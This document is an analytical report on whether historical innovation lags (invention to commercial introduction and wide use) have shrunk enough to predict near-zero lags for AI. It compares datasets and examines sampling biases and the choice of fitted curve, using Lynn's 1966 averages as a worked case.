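# Whether Trends in Innovation Lags Predict Near-Zero Lags for AI

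## What an innovation lag is and why its trend matters for AI forecasts

An innovation lag is the number of years between an invention and some later event, such as the first sale of a product built on it or its spread into general use. Historians and economists have estimated such lags for several hundred technologies of the last two centuries. These estimates are now relevant to artificial intelligence because many people think today's AI systems lack an idea nobody has had yet. On that view, the date of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) depends on when somebody finds the idea and how long it then takes to become mature technology. If that lag is still as long as it was for steam or electricity, transformative AI is decades away even if a researcher has the idea tomorrow, but if it has shrunk to almost nothing, the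 forecast depends almost entirely on when the idea is found.

### Invention, commercial introduction and wide use

Economists commonly divide the history of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, following the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. Arnulf Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, an essay on how technologies spread, illustrates these stages with the nuclear reactor. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago showed that people could start and control a nuclear chain reaction, though it supplied no commercial electricity. Grübler dates the innovation to 1958, sixteen years later, when the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began generating commercial power. Diffusion followed, and by the time he wrote, some forty years after Shippingport, the United States had more than a hundred reactors and drew about 20 percent of its electricity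 from them.

Specialists use "innovation" more narrowly than ordinary English does, where it covers everything from the first idea to the mass market. *How Innovative Are Innovations?* (Cohen, Lee and Walsh, 2021) keeps Schumpeter's sense, in which an inventor creates a novel artifact and an innovator brings it to market. This report uses three plainer terms to avoid confusion. *Invention* is the first working demonstration or full publication of an idea. *Commercial introduction* is the first sale or paid use of a product built on it. *Wide use* begins when the technology is the standard method in its field or has a mass market.

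So the reactor has more than one innovation lag, and "the lag for nuclear power" means little unless the end event is specified. The lag from invention to commercial introduction was sixteen years. The lag to wide use is harder to state, because Grübler's forty years end at the time of writing, and reactors may have reached a fifth of US electricity supply some time before that. It is also debatable whether a fifth counts as wide use. Nuclear power plainly had a mass market by then, but it was not the standard way to make electricity.

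The start event also needs to be defined carefully. *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, a chapter from a 1980s study of technology and employment, dates the invention of the transistor to the period from the late 1930s, when Bell Telephone Laboratories began a basic research programme in solid-state physics, to 1947, when the first working model was built. Texas Instruments introduced the silicon junction transistor in 1954. The lag is seven years if counted from the working model, as in the definition above, and about twice that or more if counted from the start of the programme. The chapter also notes that the stages overlap, since engineers and physicists were still doing fundamental research on transistors while firms were selling them.

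Only successful inventions have a lag, so an average lag shows how long those inventions took but not how likely a new idea is to succeed. Grübler stresses that most inventions come to nothing. In the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks from wood-burning locomotives. None of them solved the problem, which went away when railways changed to diesel and electric engines.

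### The argument for long timelines

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, disputes a common objection to worrying about AI. The objection is that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence, so general AI needs a new paradigm and must be a long way off. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a new paradigm could turn up soon. The post applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected further wait for something is about as long as the wait so far, and gets a 25 percent chance of an advance as big as the LLM within three years. Somebody who accepts odds like those and still thinks transformative AI is decades off has to be assuming a long delay after the idea arrives.

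There is plenty of historical evidence on innovation lags. Grübler reports a typical lag of fifteen to forty years between invention and commercial introduction, based on an analysis of several hundred major innovations. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He estimates that software then takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, even though an extra copy costs nothing to make. He thinks reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Commercial versions were shipping fifteen years later, but its descendants did not run most back-end systems until a free version, Linux, had spread for another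 couple of decades.

*Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, an essay from 2024, describes the same pattern for steam. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, steamships and locomotives came after about a hundred years, and farmers were still ploughing with horses after two hundred. The essay attributes these delays to specific limitations of Newcomen's engine. It moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, it burned so much fuel that it paid only where coal was cheap, and it was far too heavy to put on wheels. Engineers had to solve each problem separately. Electric motors were ready long before factories were, because owners gained most only after redesigning their buildings around many small motors instead of one central shaft.

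The argument for long timelines adds the two lags together. At the short end of both ranges, an idea published in 2026 would take fifteen years to reach commercial introduction and another twenty to reach wide use, so it would mature in the early 2060s.

One version of this view does not depend on a missing idea. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the thesis of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which each advance passes through invention, product development and adoption, and its effects on the world unfold over decades. Some people who hold this view still expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* acknowledges that each transition was quicker than the one before, with agriculture taking thousands of years to spread and industry taking centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. *Why I think AI take off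 is relatively slow* says electricity took up to forty years to spread and expects AI to spread faster.

### The reply, and the three claims inside it

The reply starts from that concession. An average over two centuries combines the lag for the steam locomotive with the lag for the transistor. If lags fell steadily through the twentieth century, that average is out of date, and a forecaster should use the lag that the trend gives for today.

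The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar argument about household technologies in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It starts from a chart of how many US homes had technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens in each year. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70 percent of households, and the telephone about six. Epoch AI fitted a straight line that falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, leaving out technologies that had not reached 70 percent in the data, such as the internet. Extended to 2022, the line predicts that a new technology would take about 13 years to reach 70 percent and about 8 to reach 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10 percent of the US population as weekly users.

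These figures measure the time from a product's commercial introduction to its wide use, and exclude the years between invention and commercial introduction. The bold form of the reply covers both periods: if the decline continues far enough, a new AI idea will become mature technology almost as soon as it is published. That conclusion depends on three claims, which people tend to assert together but which can be tested separately.

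1. Innovation lags did get shorter over the twentieth century.
2. The trend can be extended to the present.
3. AI follows the trend.

Historical datasets on lags disagree, so it is less clear that lags shrank than the household chart suggests. *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy* concluded in the 1980s that neither innovation nor diffusion had sped up across the board. It cited 1966 work by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found little or no sign that technologies had spread faster after the Second World War.

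Extending the trend requires a separate assumption that lags will keep shrinking. Epoch AI's household data stop in 2005, so its figure for 2022 is an extrapolation. Its line for the time to reach 10 percent of homes even slopes slightly upward, which Epoch AI attributes to the small number of cases. The century-long decline might continue, or it might level off above zero. If it levels off, a forecaster would still be right to use a lag shorter than the old average, but not one close to zero.

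AI is only one field, and people have given reasons to expect its lags to be shorter or longer than the trend suggests. A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* replied that paradigm shifts in AI can be "frighteningly fast". Others there argued that every earlier technology spread only as fast as people could fit it into the economy, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself. But a commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, a post about how abruptly a new kind of AI might arrive, thought that researchers needed many years to get from the core of a modern LLM to the systems people now use, even though a thirty-page guide could convey that core.

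Arguments like these concern causes, and a cause specific to AI could make its lags short even if lags in general had never fallen. Astral Codex Ten proposes one such cause, arguing that most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent building up scale, and that the next idea will not have to wait for scale because AI companies now have it. If so, a short lag in AI would support forecasts of fast progress but would be very weak evidence about the twentieth-century trend.

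### Backpropagation, ImageNet, the transformer and ChatGPT

Testing the claim about AI requires dates for AI inventions and for the innovations they led to. The two most common pairs are backpropagation with the deep learning of the ImageNet era, and the transformer with ChatGPT. All four involve neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers.

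Backpropagation is a method of training such a network. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards, layer by layer, to find how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts every connection a little to reduce the error. Repeating this over many examples lets a network learn a task that nobody has written out as rules.

ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for a yearly image recognition contest. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won by a wide margin with a network that had many layers. Training such networks is called "deep learning". Brooks takes 2012 as the point when trained networks began to displace older methods of labelling images.

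The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers introduced for translating text. It can relate each word in a passage directly to every other word. During training, it can process all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, which makes it practical to train very large networks on very large amounts of text. Nearly all LLMs are transformers.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It let anyone use a transformer-based language model through a simple chat page. OpenAI had trained the model further on human judgments of good and bad answers. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months.

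The two pairs end at different kinds of events. ImageNet marks a change in what researchers used and involved no sale, while ChatGPT was a mass-market consumer product. Comparing the two intervals therefore means comparing the lag before a field accepts an innovation with the lag before it becomes a popular product.

### What "near zero" can mean

People who say lags are falling toward "near zero" may mean several different things, and evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another.

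Sometimes they mean that a fitted curve reaches zero, which depends partly on the type of curve chosen. A straight line through Epoch AI's two household figures, 40 years in 1900 and 17 in 2000, reaches zero in about 2074. After that it predicts negative lags, meaning that households would adopt products before firms sold them. A curve that falls by a constant percentage each year through the same two points still gives a lag of about nine years in 2074 and never reaches zero.

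They may instead mean a lag of months, as when a team demonstrates an idea in spring and a company sells a product built on it by autumn. This claim is about particular cases, so their dates can confirm or refute it without a trend curve.

Or they may mean a lag too short to matter to a forecast. How short that is depends on the forecast. If a forecaster thinks the missing idea could come at any time between 2028 and 2058, adding two years for it to mature barely changes the answer, so two years is near zero for that purpose, even though no curve has reached zero and no product appeared within months. Two years would matter to a government that hoped to use them to write rules for the new technology.

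## Choosing lag data and a date to plot it against

Whether innovation lags shrank over the twentieth century depends on which lags a researcher measures and which date they plot them against. At least six studies offer figures a forecaster could use. Their average lags range from about eight years to more than fifty, largely because the studies choose different events as the start and end of a lag. Even within a single dataset, a trend can disappear when an analyst plots the lags against the year of launch instead of the year of invention.

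### Six studies and the intervals they time

Frank Lynn prepared the oldest of these studies in 1966 for a US government commission on automation. He followed 20 major innovations from technical discovery to commercial use and found a shorter lag in each later period.

Two later studies come from marketing research. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, timed 32 household products from the last patent before launch to the start of substantial sales. Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009), in *Innovations' Origins*, timed 29 radical innovations from a much earlier point, the initial concept, to the mass market.

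In the other three studies, economists examine how technologies spread between countries by estimating adoption lags, the years from an invention to its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) raises the number to 25. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, raises it to 31 by adding mobile networks and clean energy.

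| Study | Start event | End event | Cases | Period | Average lag | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn | Technical discovery | Commercial use | 20 innovations | 1885–1964 | Differs by period | Shorter in each later period |
| Kohli and colleagues | Last patent before launch | Start of substantial sales | 32 US consumer durables | Inventions of 1889–1972 | 8.3 years | None against launch year |
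| Golder and colleagues | Initial concept | Mass-market commercialisation | 29 radical innovations | — | At least 50 years | No headline trend |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Estimated arrival in a country | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Data for 1820–2003 | 47 years | 4.3 years shorter per decade of invention date |
| Comin and Mestieri | Invention | Estimated arrival in a country | 25 technologies, 139 countries | Inventions of 1779–1983 | 42 years | 1.1% shorter per year of invention date |
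| Fink and colleagues | Invention, or commercial launch for mobile networks | Estimated arrival in a country | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Inventions of 1779–2009 | 41 years | 1.1% shorter per year of invention date |

The 47-year average comes from a 2008 draft. The average is 45 years in the version that Hobijn and Comin (2010) published under the same title.

The personal computer shows how little these intervals have in common. Kohli and colleagues date its invention to 1962 and its launch to 1975, a lag of 13 years. Comin and Mestieri date its invention to 1973 and estimate that it took 14 years on average to reach a country, or until 1987. The two lags are almost the same length, but the periods they cover overlap by only two years.

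Pooling the datasets would therefore produce trends that come from their different definitions of a lag. If an analyst took early innovations from Golder and colleagues and later ones from Kohli and colleagues, lags would seem to fall from about fifty years to about eight, mostly because the later lags are measured from a patent instead of a concept. Each curve has to come from a single dataset, and its result applies only to the interval that dataset measures.

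The long lags in Golder and colleagues also include many changes in which firm led development. They found that 76 percent of the firms that were first to commercialise an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market. Stages of development took longer when the leading firm changed between the beginning and the end. An interval that starts at the last patent leaves out much of this history.

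### Thirty-two household products

Kohli and colleagues call their interval "incubation time" and explain it using the zipper, which is not in their sample. The first zipper patent dates from 1893, a patent on the modern design followed in 1913, and sales did not take off until the 1930s. They count incubation from 1913, and counting from the first patent instead would add twenty years.

They chose the last patent before launch to keep their estimates low. They define "launch" as the year when records of substantial sales begin. This can be later than commercial introduction, because a firm may already have been selling the product for years in quantities too small for a trade association to track. It is also earlier than wide use, since sales took an average of almost twenty more years to peak.

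The mean lag was 8.3 years and the median was 7. Fourteen of the 32 products took five years or less. The electric knife had no lag, since its patent and substantial sales both came in 1963. The dishwasher had the longest lag, 23 years, from 1889 to 1912. Room air conditioners took 22 years and video recorders took 17.

Consumer electronics had the longest average lag, at 9.6 years, compared with 9.2 for major appliances and 6.1 for kitchen and household gadgets. Most of the electronic products were recent, so if lags were shrinking quickly, we would expect electronics to have the shortest average.

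The study offers several possible causes of delay but no theory that fits every case. Some products needed complementary products first, such as recorded tapes for video recorders. Others, such as dishwashers, required people to change habits like how a family divided its chores. Air conditioners took 22 years even though they had little need for complementary products.

The lag seems to measure something real, because it helps predict what happens after launch. Products with longer lags tended to take longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. In one comparison of forecasting methods, adding the lag to a model based on product category, launch year and early sales cut the average error from 33.1 to 26.1 percent.

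Kohli and colleagues had predicted that the lag would show no trend over time, and its correlation with launch year was 0.02. This is weak evidence that the lag is constant, because the sample has only 32 products and, as they point out, random errors in the dates push a correlation towards zero. The slope of a line fitted to their data has a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.9 years per decade to a rise of about 1.0. At the steepest fall in that range, the lag would shrink by nine years over a century, which is more than the average lag.

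### How economists estimate an adoption lag

For most countries, nobody recorded when the first steamship or telephone arrived. Comin and Hobijn therefore estimated the date from how use of the technology grew afterwards, measured by yearly quantities such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships or the number of cars. They assume that, allowing for national income and a steady trend, use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then more slowly.

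Comin and Hobijn identify the lag from one term in their equation, ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*), the natural logarithm of the years since the technology arrived in a country. Here *t* is the current year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The term rises by about 1/(*t* − *τ* − *D*) a year, which is 0.1 ten years after arrival and 0.02 after fifty. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently. They estimate the common features of each curve from US data, then find the value of *D* that best fits each other country.

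The lags for steam and motor ships are counted from 1788, the year of the first US patent on a steamboat design. The estimated arrival dates are 1813 in the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 in Argentina (80 years), 1901 in Japan (113 years) and 1959 in Nigeria (171 years). An average across countries therefore mostly measures how long technologies took to travel. The American figure is more useful for forecasting how soon an AI idea will mature in the country that produced it.

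Many of the estimates are unusable. The method needs data from the early, curved part of the growth path, and without those data it can put a technology's arrival long before its invention. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues kept 1,275 of 2,233.

The lags that remain are much shorter for later inventions. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies 4.3 years faster for each decade later they were invented, at almost the same rate before and after 1950. They add that this trend "cannot go on forever". In both later papers, the lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each year later a technology was invented, which would halve the lag every 60 to 65 years.

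Much of that decline comes from poorer countries catching up. Among the rich countries that Comin and Mestieri class as Western, the lag shrinks by only 0.76 percent a year. Fink and colleagues find a decline of 0.68 percent a year for advanced economies, which would halve the lag in about a century. The lag measures when a technology arrives, not how widely it is used. Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as Western countries do.

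The newest technologies in these data also have different start events. Fink and colleagues measure lags for solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell, and for electric vehicles from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype. But they measure lags for the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) from commercial launch, in 1991, 2001 and 2009, which leaves out the years of development before anyone could buy the service. The average lags are 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric vehicles, but 8, 7 and 2 for the three mobile generations.

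The paper reports that lags fell by 5.7 percent a year for inventions after 1990, but that figure depends entirely on three mobile networks with unusually late start events. Its abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000, which doesn't match its results, since the only two such technologies are 3G and 4G. The two-century trend depends less on the mobile networks. A line fitted to the logarithms of the 31 average lags shows lags falling by 1.2 percent a year, or 1.0 percent without the three mobile networks.

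### Invention year or launch year

Kohli and colleagues compared their lags with the year of launch, while the economists compared theirs with the year of invention. This choice changes the answer, as the 32 household products show.

The same products and lags show different trends depending on whether the lags are plotted against launch year or invention year. The correlation between lag and launch year is 0.02, and the fitted line is almost flat. The correlation between lag and invention year is −0.22, and the fitted line falls by 0.054 years per year, or about half a year per decade. This line predicts a lag of 10.9 years for an invention from 1889 and 6.4 years for one from 1972.

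A product's launch year is its patent year plus its lag, so a product patented in 1930 with a nine-year lag launched in 1939. An unusually long lag therefore makes the launch year later, which pushes the correlation between lag and launch year upwards.

The size of the effect follows from the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Since the end year equals the start year plus the lag:

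covariance(lag, end year)
= covariance(lag, start year + lag)
= covariance(lag, start year) + covariance(lag, lag)
= covariance(lag, start year) + variance(lag)

For the household products, the covariance of the lag with invention year is −32.0 and the variance of the lag is 34.3. Their sum, 2.3, is the covariance of the lag with launch year. The variance almost cancels the negative covariance, so the lag trends downward when plotted against invention year but has almost no trend when plotted against launch year.

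The same identity can produce a downward slope against invention year even without a trend by launch year. If lags are uncorrelated with launch year, their covariance with invention year must equal minus their variance. For these products, that would give a slope of −0.058 years per year, and the actual slope is −0.054. The downward slope therefore doesn't establish that lags fell and the launch-year axis hides the fall.

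The right reading depends on how the products got into the sample. A researcher can trust the invention-year axis after listing every invention from a certain period and waiting for all of them to launch, but will get a false decline on that axis by listing products that launched in a certain period. The household products look more like a list of launches, because they are all successful products that earlier researchers had studied, and none launched before 1908.

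The dishwasher, invented in 1889, is the only product in the sample with an invention date before 1905. The sample only covers launches from 1908 onwards, so a product invented in 1889 could be included only if it took at least 19 years to launch. Without the dishwasher, the slope against invention year shrinks from −0.054 to −0.016 and the correlation from −0.22 to −0.07. Even with the dishwasher included, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.14 to +0.03, so the data are compatible with no trend.

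Invention year is still the natural axis for a forecast about AI, because a forecaster would know when an idea appeared and want to predict how long it will take to launch. But plotting lags against launch year gives a useful check. Launch year is invention year plus the lag, and variance is never negative, so lags that fall with launch year must also fall with invention year. A fall with invention year alone may come from how the sample was built.

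Later technologies reached the average country faster, whether their adoption lags are plotted against invention year or arrival year. Across the 31 average lags from Fink and colleagues, the correlation between lag and invention year is −0.90. Adding each average lag to its invention year gives a typical arrival year, and the correlation between lag and arrival year is still −0.71. The household products provide no comparable evidence that firms got faster at turning a patent into substantial sales.

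### Recent inventions whose lags have not ended

A dataset can only include a lag that has ended. This leaves out recent inventions that are still on their way to market, a problem called right-truncation. The recent inventions that do appear reached the market quickly, so recent lags look short.

Imagine that inventors produce two inventions every ten years, one that always takes 5 years to reach the market and one that always takes 25. Nothing ever speeds up, and the true average is always 15 years. A historian surveys the market at the end of 2000:

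| Invention year | Quick invention arrives | Slow invention arrives | Average lag in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1965 | 1985 | 15 years |
| 1970 | 1975 | 1995 | 15 years |
| 1980 | 1985 | 2005, too late for the survey | 5 years |
| 1990 | 1995 | 2015, too late for the survey | 5 years |

The average lag falls by two thirds between 1970 and 1980 when plotted against invention year, even though the underlying lags haven't changed, but it stays flat when plotted against arrival year. The two inventions that arrive in 1985, a quick one from 1980 and a slow one from 1960, have an average lag of 15 years, as do the two that arrive in 1995. Right-truncation therefore distorts the trend by invention year but not the trend by arrival year, at least when the survey reaches far enough back to include the older slow inventions.

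The usual precaution is to drop inventions too recent for a long lag to have ended. In the household data, the longest lag is 23 years and the latest launches are in 1983, which leaves only the 23 products invented up to 1960. This barely changes the slope of lag against invention year, from −0.054 to −0.058. Dropping the dishwasher as well makes the slope slightly positive, at about +0.015. The apparent decline in this sample therefore comes more from missing quick products at the beginning than from missing slow ones at the end.

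Right-truncation is easier to see in another result from the same study. Kohli and colleagues report that the time from launch to peak sales fell sharply, with a correlation of −0.61 with launch year. This lag starts at launch, so plotting it against launch year risks right-truncation. The calculation excludes four products, all from 1975 or later, that had not reached their peak when the sales data ended in 1992: the video recorder, the CD player, the personal computer and the mobile phone.

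Their absence could affect the correlation considerably. If each of the four had peaked immediately after the data ended, the correlation would be −0.62, almost the same as before. If each had taken 25 years to peak, it would be only −0.40. Some decline remains in both cases, so right-truncation probably exaggerates the trend but doesn't account for all of it.

The adoption lags face the same risk, because the data for 4G end in 2023, fourteen years after its launch. A country that takes twenty years to adopt it would not have a measurable lag yet. But nearly all the estimated lags for 4G are four years or less, so there is little sign that the data end too early to include many slow countries. This is hard to confirm because Fink and colleagues could use the estimates for only 32 of the 54 countries with 4G data and discarded the rest.

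### Other biases in the samples

All six studies follow only technologies that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues say they left out failures partly because data on them are hard to get, and Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with broad data from both rich and poor countries. Errors in invention dates also create a false decline on the invention-year axis, because dating an invention five years too late both moves it to the right on the chart and makes its lag five years shorter. Measuring the lag from the last patent before launch can understate it, because the start date is chosen by working backwards from the end event. A firm that patents one more improvement the year before its product goes on sale will appear to have a lag of one year, even if it spent twenty years on the product.

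## Fitting a straight line, an exponential and a curve with a floor

After choosing a dataset, a forecaster still has to choose a curve to fit to it. Two curves that nearly match for the twentieth century can give very different lags for 2026, one above ten years and the other below zero. For example, the three average lags in Lynn's study lie almost exactly on a straight line that reached zero decades ago, but they are also compatible with a lag that never falls below ten years.

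### Three curves and what each assumes

Let *L* be the lag in years and *t* the year, counted from any convenient starting point. The three curves are:

- a straight line, *L* = *a* − *bt*
- an exponential, *L* = *A*·exp(−*kt*)
- an exponential with a floor, *L* = *c* + *A*·exp(−*kt*)

With a straight line, the lag falls by *b* years every calendar year. Any downward-sloping line reaches zero, at *t* = *a*/*b*, and then goes negative. A line would make sense if each decade removed a fixed amount of delay, for example if better communications saved four years in one decade and better laboratories saved four in the next. But such savings can't continue indefinitely, because a two-year lag can't shrink by four years. At best, the line describes the period before the decline slows.

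On the exponential, the lag shrinks by the same percentage every year, so its halving time is fixed at ln 2/*k*, or about 0.69/*k*. This would happen if every step between an invention and its sale got faster by the same percentage each year, say 2 percent. The curve never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below any positive lag, even a day.

The third curve adds a part of the lag, *c*, that doesn't shrink. Kohli and colleagues list several causes of delay that might belong in *c*, such as legally required testing of new drugs and the time a chip factory needs before it can produce chips of acceptable quality in steady quantities. Other causes on their list look easier to remove. For instance, a large firm may hold back a new product to protect sales of its old one, but a competitor could end that delay at once.

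A forecaster can look for a floor by checking whether the lag's yearly percentage decline slows over time. On the third curve, the lag falls at a rate of *k*(*L* − *c*) years per year, which as a fraction of the lag is *k*(1 − *c*/*L*). This fraction shrinks as *L* gets closer to *c*, whereas without a floor it would stay at *k*. With a floor of ten years, for example, the yearly percentage fall would be 0.73*k* when the lag is 37 years but only 0.29*k* when it is 14.

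Researchers often assume one of these curves when they report a trend. Comin and Hobijn report that adoption lags fall by 4.3 years per decade, which is a straight line, while Comin and Mestieri report a fall of 1.1 percent a year, which is an exponential. Near the middle of the data, a 42-year lag falls by 0.46 years annually on the exponential and 0.43 on the straight line, so the two curves hardly differ until they are extended beyond the data.

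### Estimating the curves, and the trouble with zero lags

Analysts usually fit a straight line by least squares, which picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the actual lags and the line. Taking natural logarithms turns the exponential into a straight line too, because ln *L* = ln *A* − *kt*, so most analysts fit it by running the same calculation on the logarithms of the lags.

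With logarithms, predicting 20 years for a lag of 10 counts as the same size of error as predicting two years for a lag of one. This has some appeal when lags differ by large multiples, as adoption lags do. Comin and Mestieri report a tenfold difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their estimates.

The drawback is that very short lags get enormous weight, and a lag of zero has no logarithm. One of the 32 household products, the electric knife, has a lag of zero. An analyst could drop it or give it a small positive value, on the grounds that the true lag must have been weeks or months. Dropping it gives a halving time of 153 years for the other 31 products. Counting it as half a year gives 87 years, and counting it as one month gives 66. How this one product is treated can therefore more than double the estimated rate of decline, though none of the three slopes is statistically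 distinguishable from zero.

A very short lag early in the data has the opposite effect. *How Is Science Done?* lists the time from conception to realisation for 18 ideas, including medical X-rays, which took a month, from December 1895 to January 1896. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of all 18 lags, against the year of conception, has a halving time of about 84 years, compared with about 55 years when X-rays are left out.

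One solution is to fit the exponential directly to the lags in years, using a computer to find the *A* and *k* that minimize the sum of squared errors. This method can handle lags of zero.

Fitting the curve with a floor requires a search, because no transformation makes it straight while *c* is unknown. The computer can try different values of *c*, find the best *A* and *k* for each, and record how far the resulting curve misses the data. This works well only if the data include years in which the decline was visibly slowing. Testing the curve also takes more than three points, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can often pass exactly through three points even if it is the wrong one.

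### Lynn's three averages

Lynn's results appear in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Lynn divides the lag into two stages. Incubation runs from the basic discovery, with proof that it is technically feasible, to the start of commercial development. Commercial development starts when someone recognises the commercial potential and commits money to it, and ends at commercial introduction.

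| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–44 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–64 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Lynn's "incubation" ends before anyone starts developing a product, so it is a different interval from the one Kohli and colleagues call incubation.

Fitting a curve requires a date for each average. The midpoints of the periods are 1902, 1932 and 1954.5, but the last may be too late for its group. The National Commission does not specify which event placed an innovation in a period, but a note says that commercial development of the 20 innovations began between 1885 and 1950. The event can't have been the discovery, because if the last group's discoveries dated from 1945 or later, an average incubation of nine years would put the average start of commercial development in 1954 or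 later, after the last start in the sample. The start of commercial development is the most likely event, since both the first period and the range in the note begin in 1885. In that case the last group covers only 1945 to 1950, and its midpoint is about 1947.

If Lynn sorted the innovations that way, right-truncation is only a small problem. Every innovation's incubation had ended by the date used to sort it, and even one from 1950 had about fifteen years to reach the market before the report came out.

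A change in the mix of innovations is harder to rule out. Lynn's average lag was 20 years for consumer products and 34 for industrial ones, and 19 years for federally funded innovations and 31 for privately funded ones. A larger share of consumer products or federally funded innovations in the later groups would have lowered the average even if no kind of innovation got faster. A shift from entirely private to entirely federal funding would cut the average by about 12 years, roughly half of the total fall of 23. The published averages don't show how the mix changed.

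With the usual midpoints, the fitted line falls by 0.44 years per year and reaches zero in 1987. The exponential falls by 1.8 percent a year and halves every 38 years. Moving the last midpoint to 1947.5 changes the zero date to 1978 and the halving time to 34 years. The table below uses the usual midpoints and adds a curve with a floor of ten years, a value chosen for illustration.

| Curve | 1902 | 1932 | 1954.5 | Extended to 2026 | In the long run |
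|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn's averages | 37 | 24 | 14 | — | — |
| Straight line | 37.0 | 23.9 | 14.1 | −17 | Falls without limit |
| Exponential | 38.3 | 22.1 | 14.7 | 4.0 | Approaches zero |
| Exponential with a ten-year floor | 37.4 | 21.8 | 16.3 | 10.9 | Approaches ten years |

Taken at face value, the averages favour the line and count against a floor. The lag fell by 0.43 years per year between the first two midpoints and by 0.44 between the last two. The percentage decline rose from 1.4 to 2.4 percent a year, when a floor should have slowed it. Using the later midpoint for the last group makes this speed-up larger. A program fitting the floor would keep lowering *c* below zero without limit, because the lower *c* goes, the closer the curve gets to a straight line. The only curve of this form that passes through all three points has a negative *k*, so it falls faster and faster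 and never levels off.

But this doesn't rule out a floor. The curve with a ten-year floor misses Lynn's averages by at most 2.3 years, and each average rests on fewer than seven innovations if he had about the same number in each period. If one of seven innovations had taken 16 years longer, their average would rise by about that much. Three points from a period of steep decline contain almost no information about where the decline ends.

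So whether the projected lag reaches zero depends on the curve chosen, not on the data. A falling straight line always reaches zero, and the data determine only the date. An exponential approaches zero but never reaches it, and the data determine the halving time. Only the curve with a floor leaves open whether the lag levels off above zero, and Lynn's averages aren't enough to show whether it does.

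In looking ten years ahead, the National Commission assumed that a major discovery might still take as long as 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use. That figure is Lynn's most recent average carried forward unchanged, not a value from any of these curves. Extended to 1975, the straight line gives about 5 years and the exponential about 10. The Commission believed that technological development had sped up, but cautioned that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive".

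### A floor in the slower stage

The lag shrank by 23 years between the first period and the last. The incubation stage shortened by 21 years and the commercial development stage by only two, so commercial development rose from about a fifth of the lag to more than a third.

Incubation alone closely fits an exponential with a halving time of 30 years, which gives 30.5, 15.4 and 9.2 years against actual averages of 30, 16 and 9. Commercial development has no steady trend. It rose from 7 years to 8, then fell to 5. It also varies little in Lynn's other comparisons, averaging 7 years for consumer products, 6 for industrial products, and 7 with either private or federal funding. Incubation was about twice as long for industrial products as for consumer products, and twice as long with private funding as with federal funding.

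A simple model would therefore let incubation shrink exponentially and hold commercial development at its average of 6.7 years:

*L* = 6.7 + 30.5·exp(−0.0228(*t* − 1902))

The third curve has a floor of 6.7 years. It gives totals of 37.2, 22.0 and 15.9 years, each within two years of Lynn's average for that period. For 2026 it gives 8.5 years, of which incubation accounts for only 1.8. The exponential fitted to the total, using the same 20 innovations, gave 4.0 years for 2026.

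The split also explains why the totals lie so close to a straight line. Incubation fell by 14 years over the first 30 years and by 7 over the next 22.5, so its decline was slowing. Commercial development rose by one year in the first period and fell by three in the second, so the total fell by 13 years and then by 10, which is almost the same yearly rate. There is no reason to expect the two stages to keep combining in this way.

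The same thing can happen to any lag made up of several stages. As the stages that shrink quickly become short, those that shrink slowly make up more of the total, which eventually shrinks only as fast as the slowest-shrinking stage. A curve fitted while the fast-shrinking stages still make up most of the total will not capture this slowdown.

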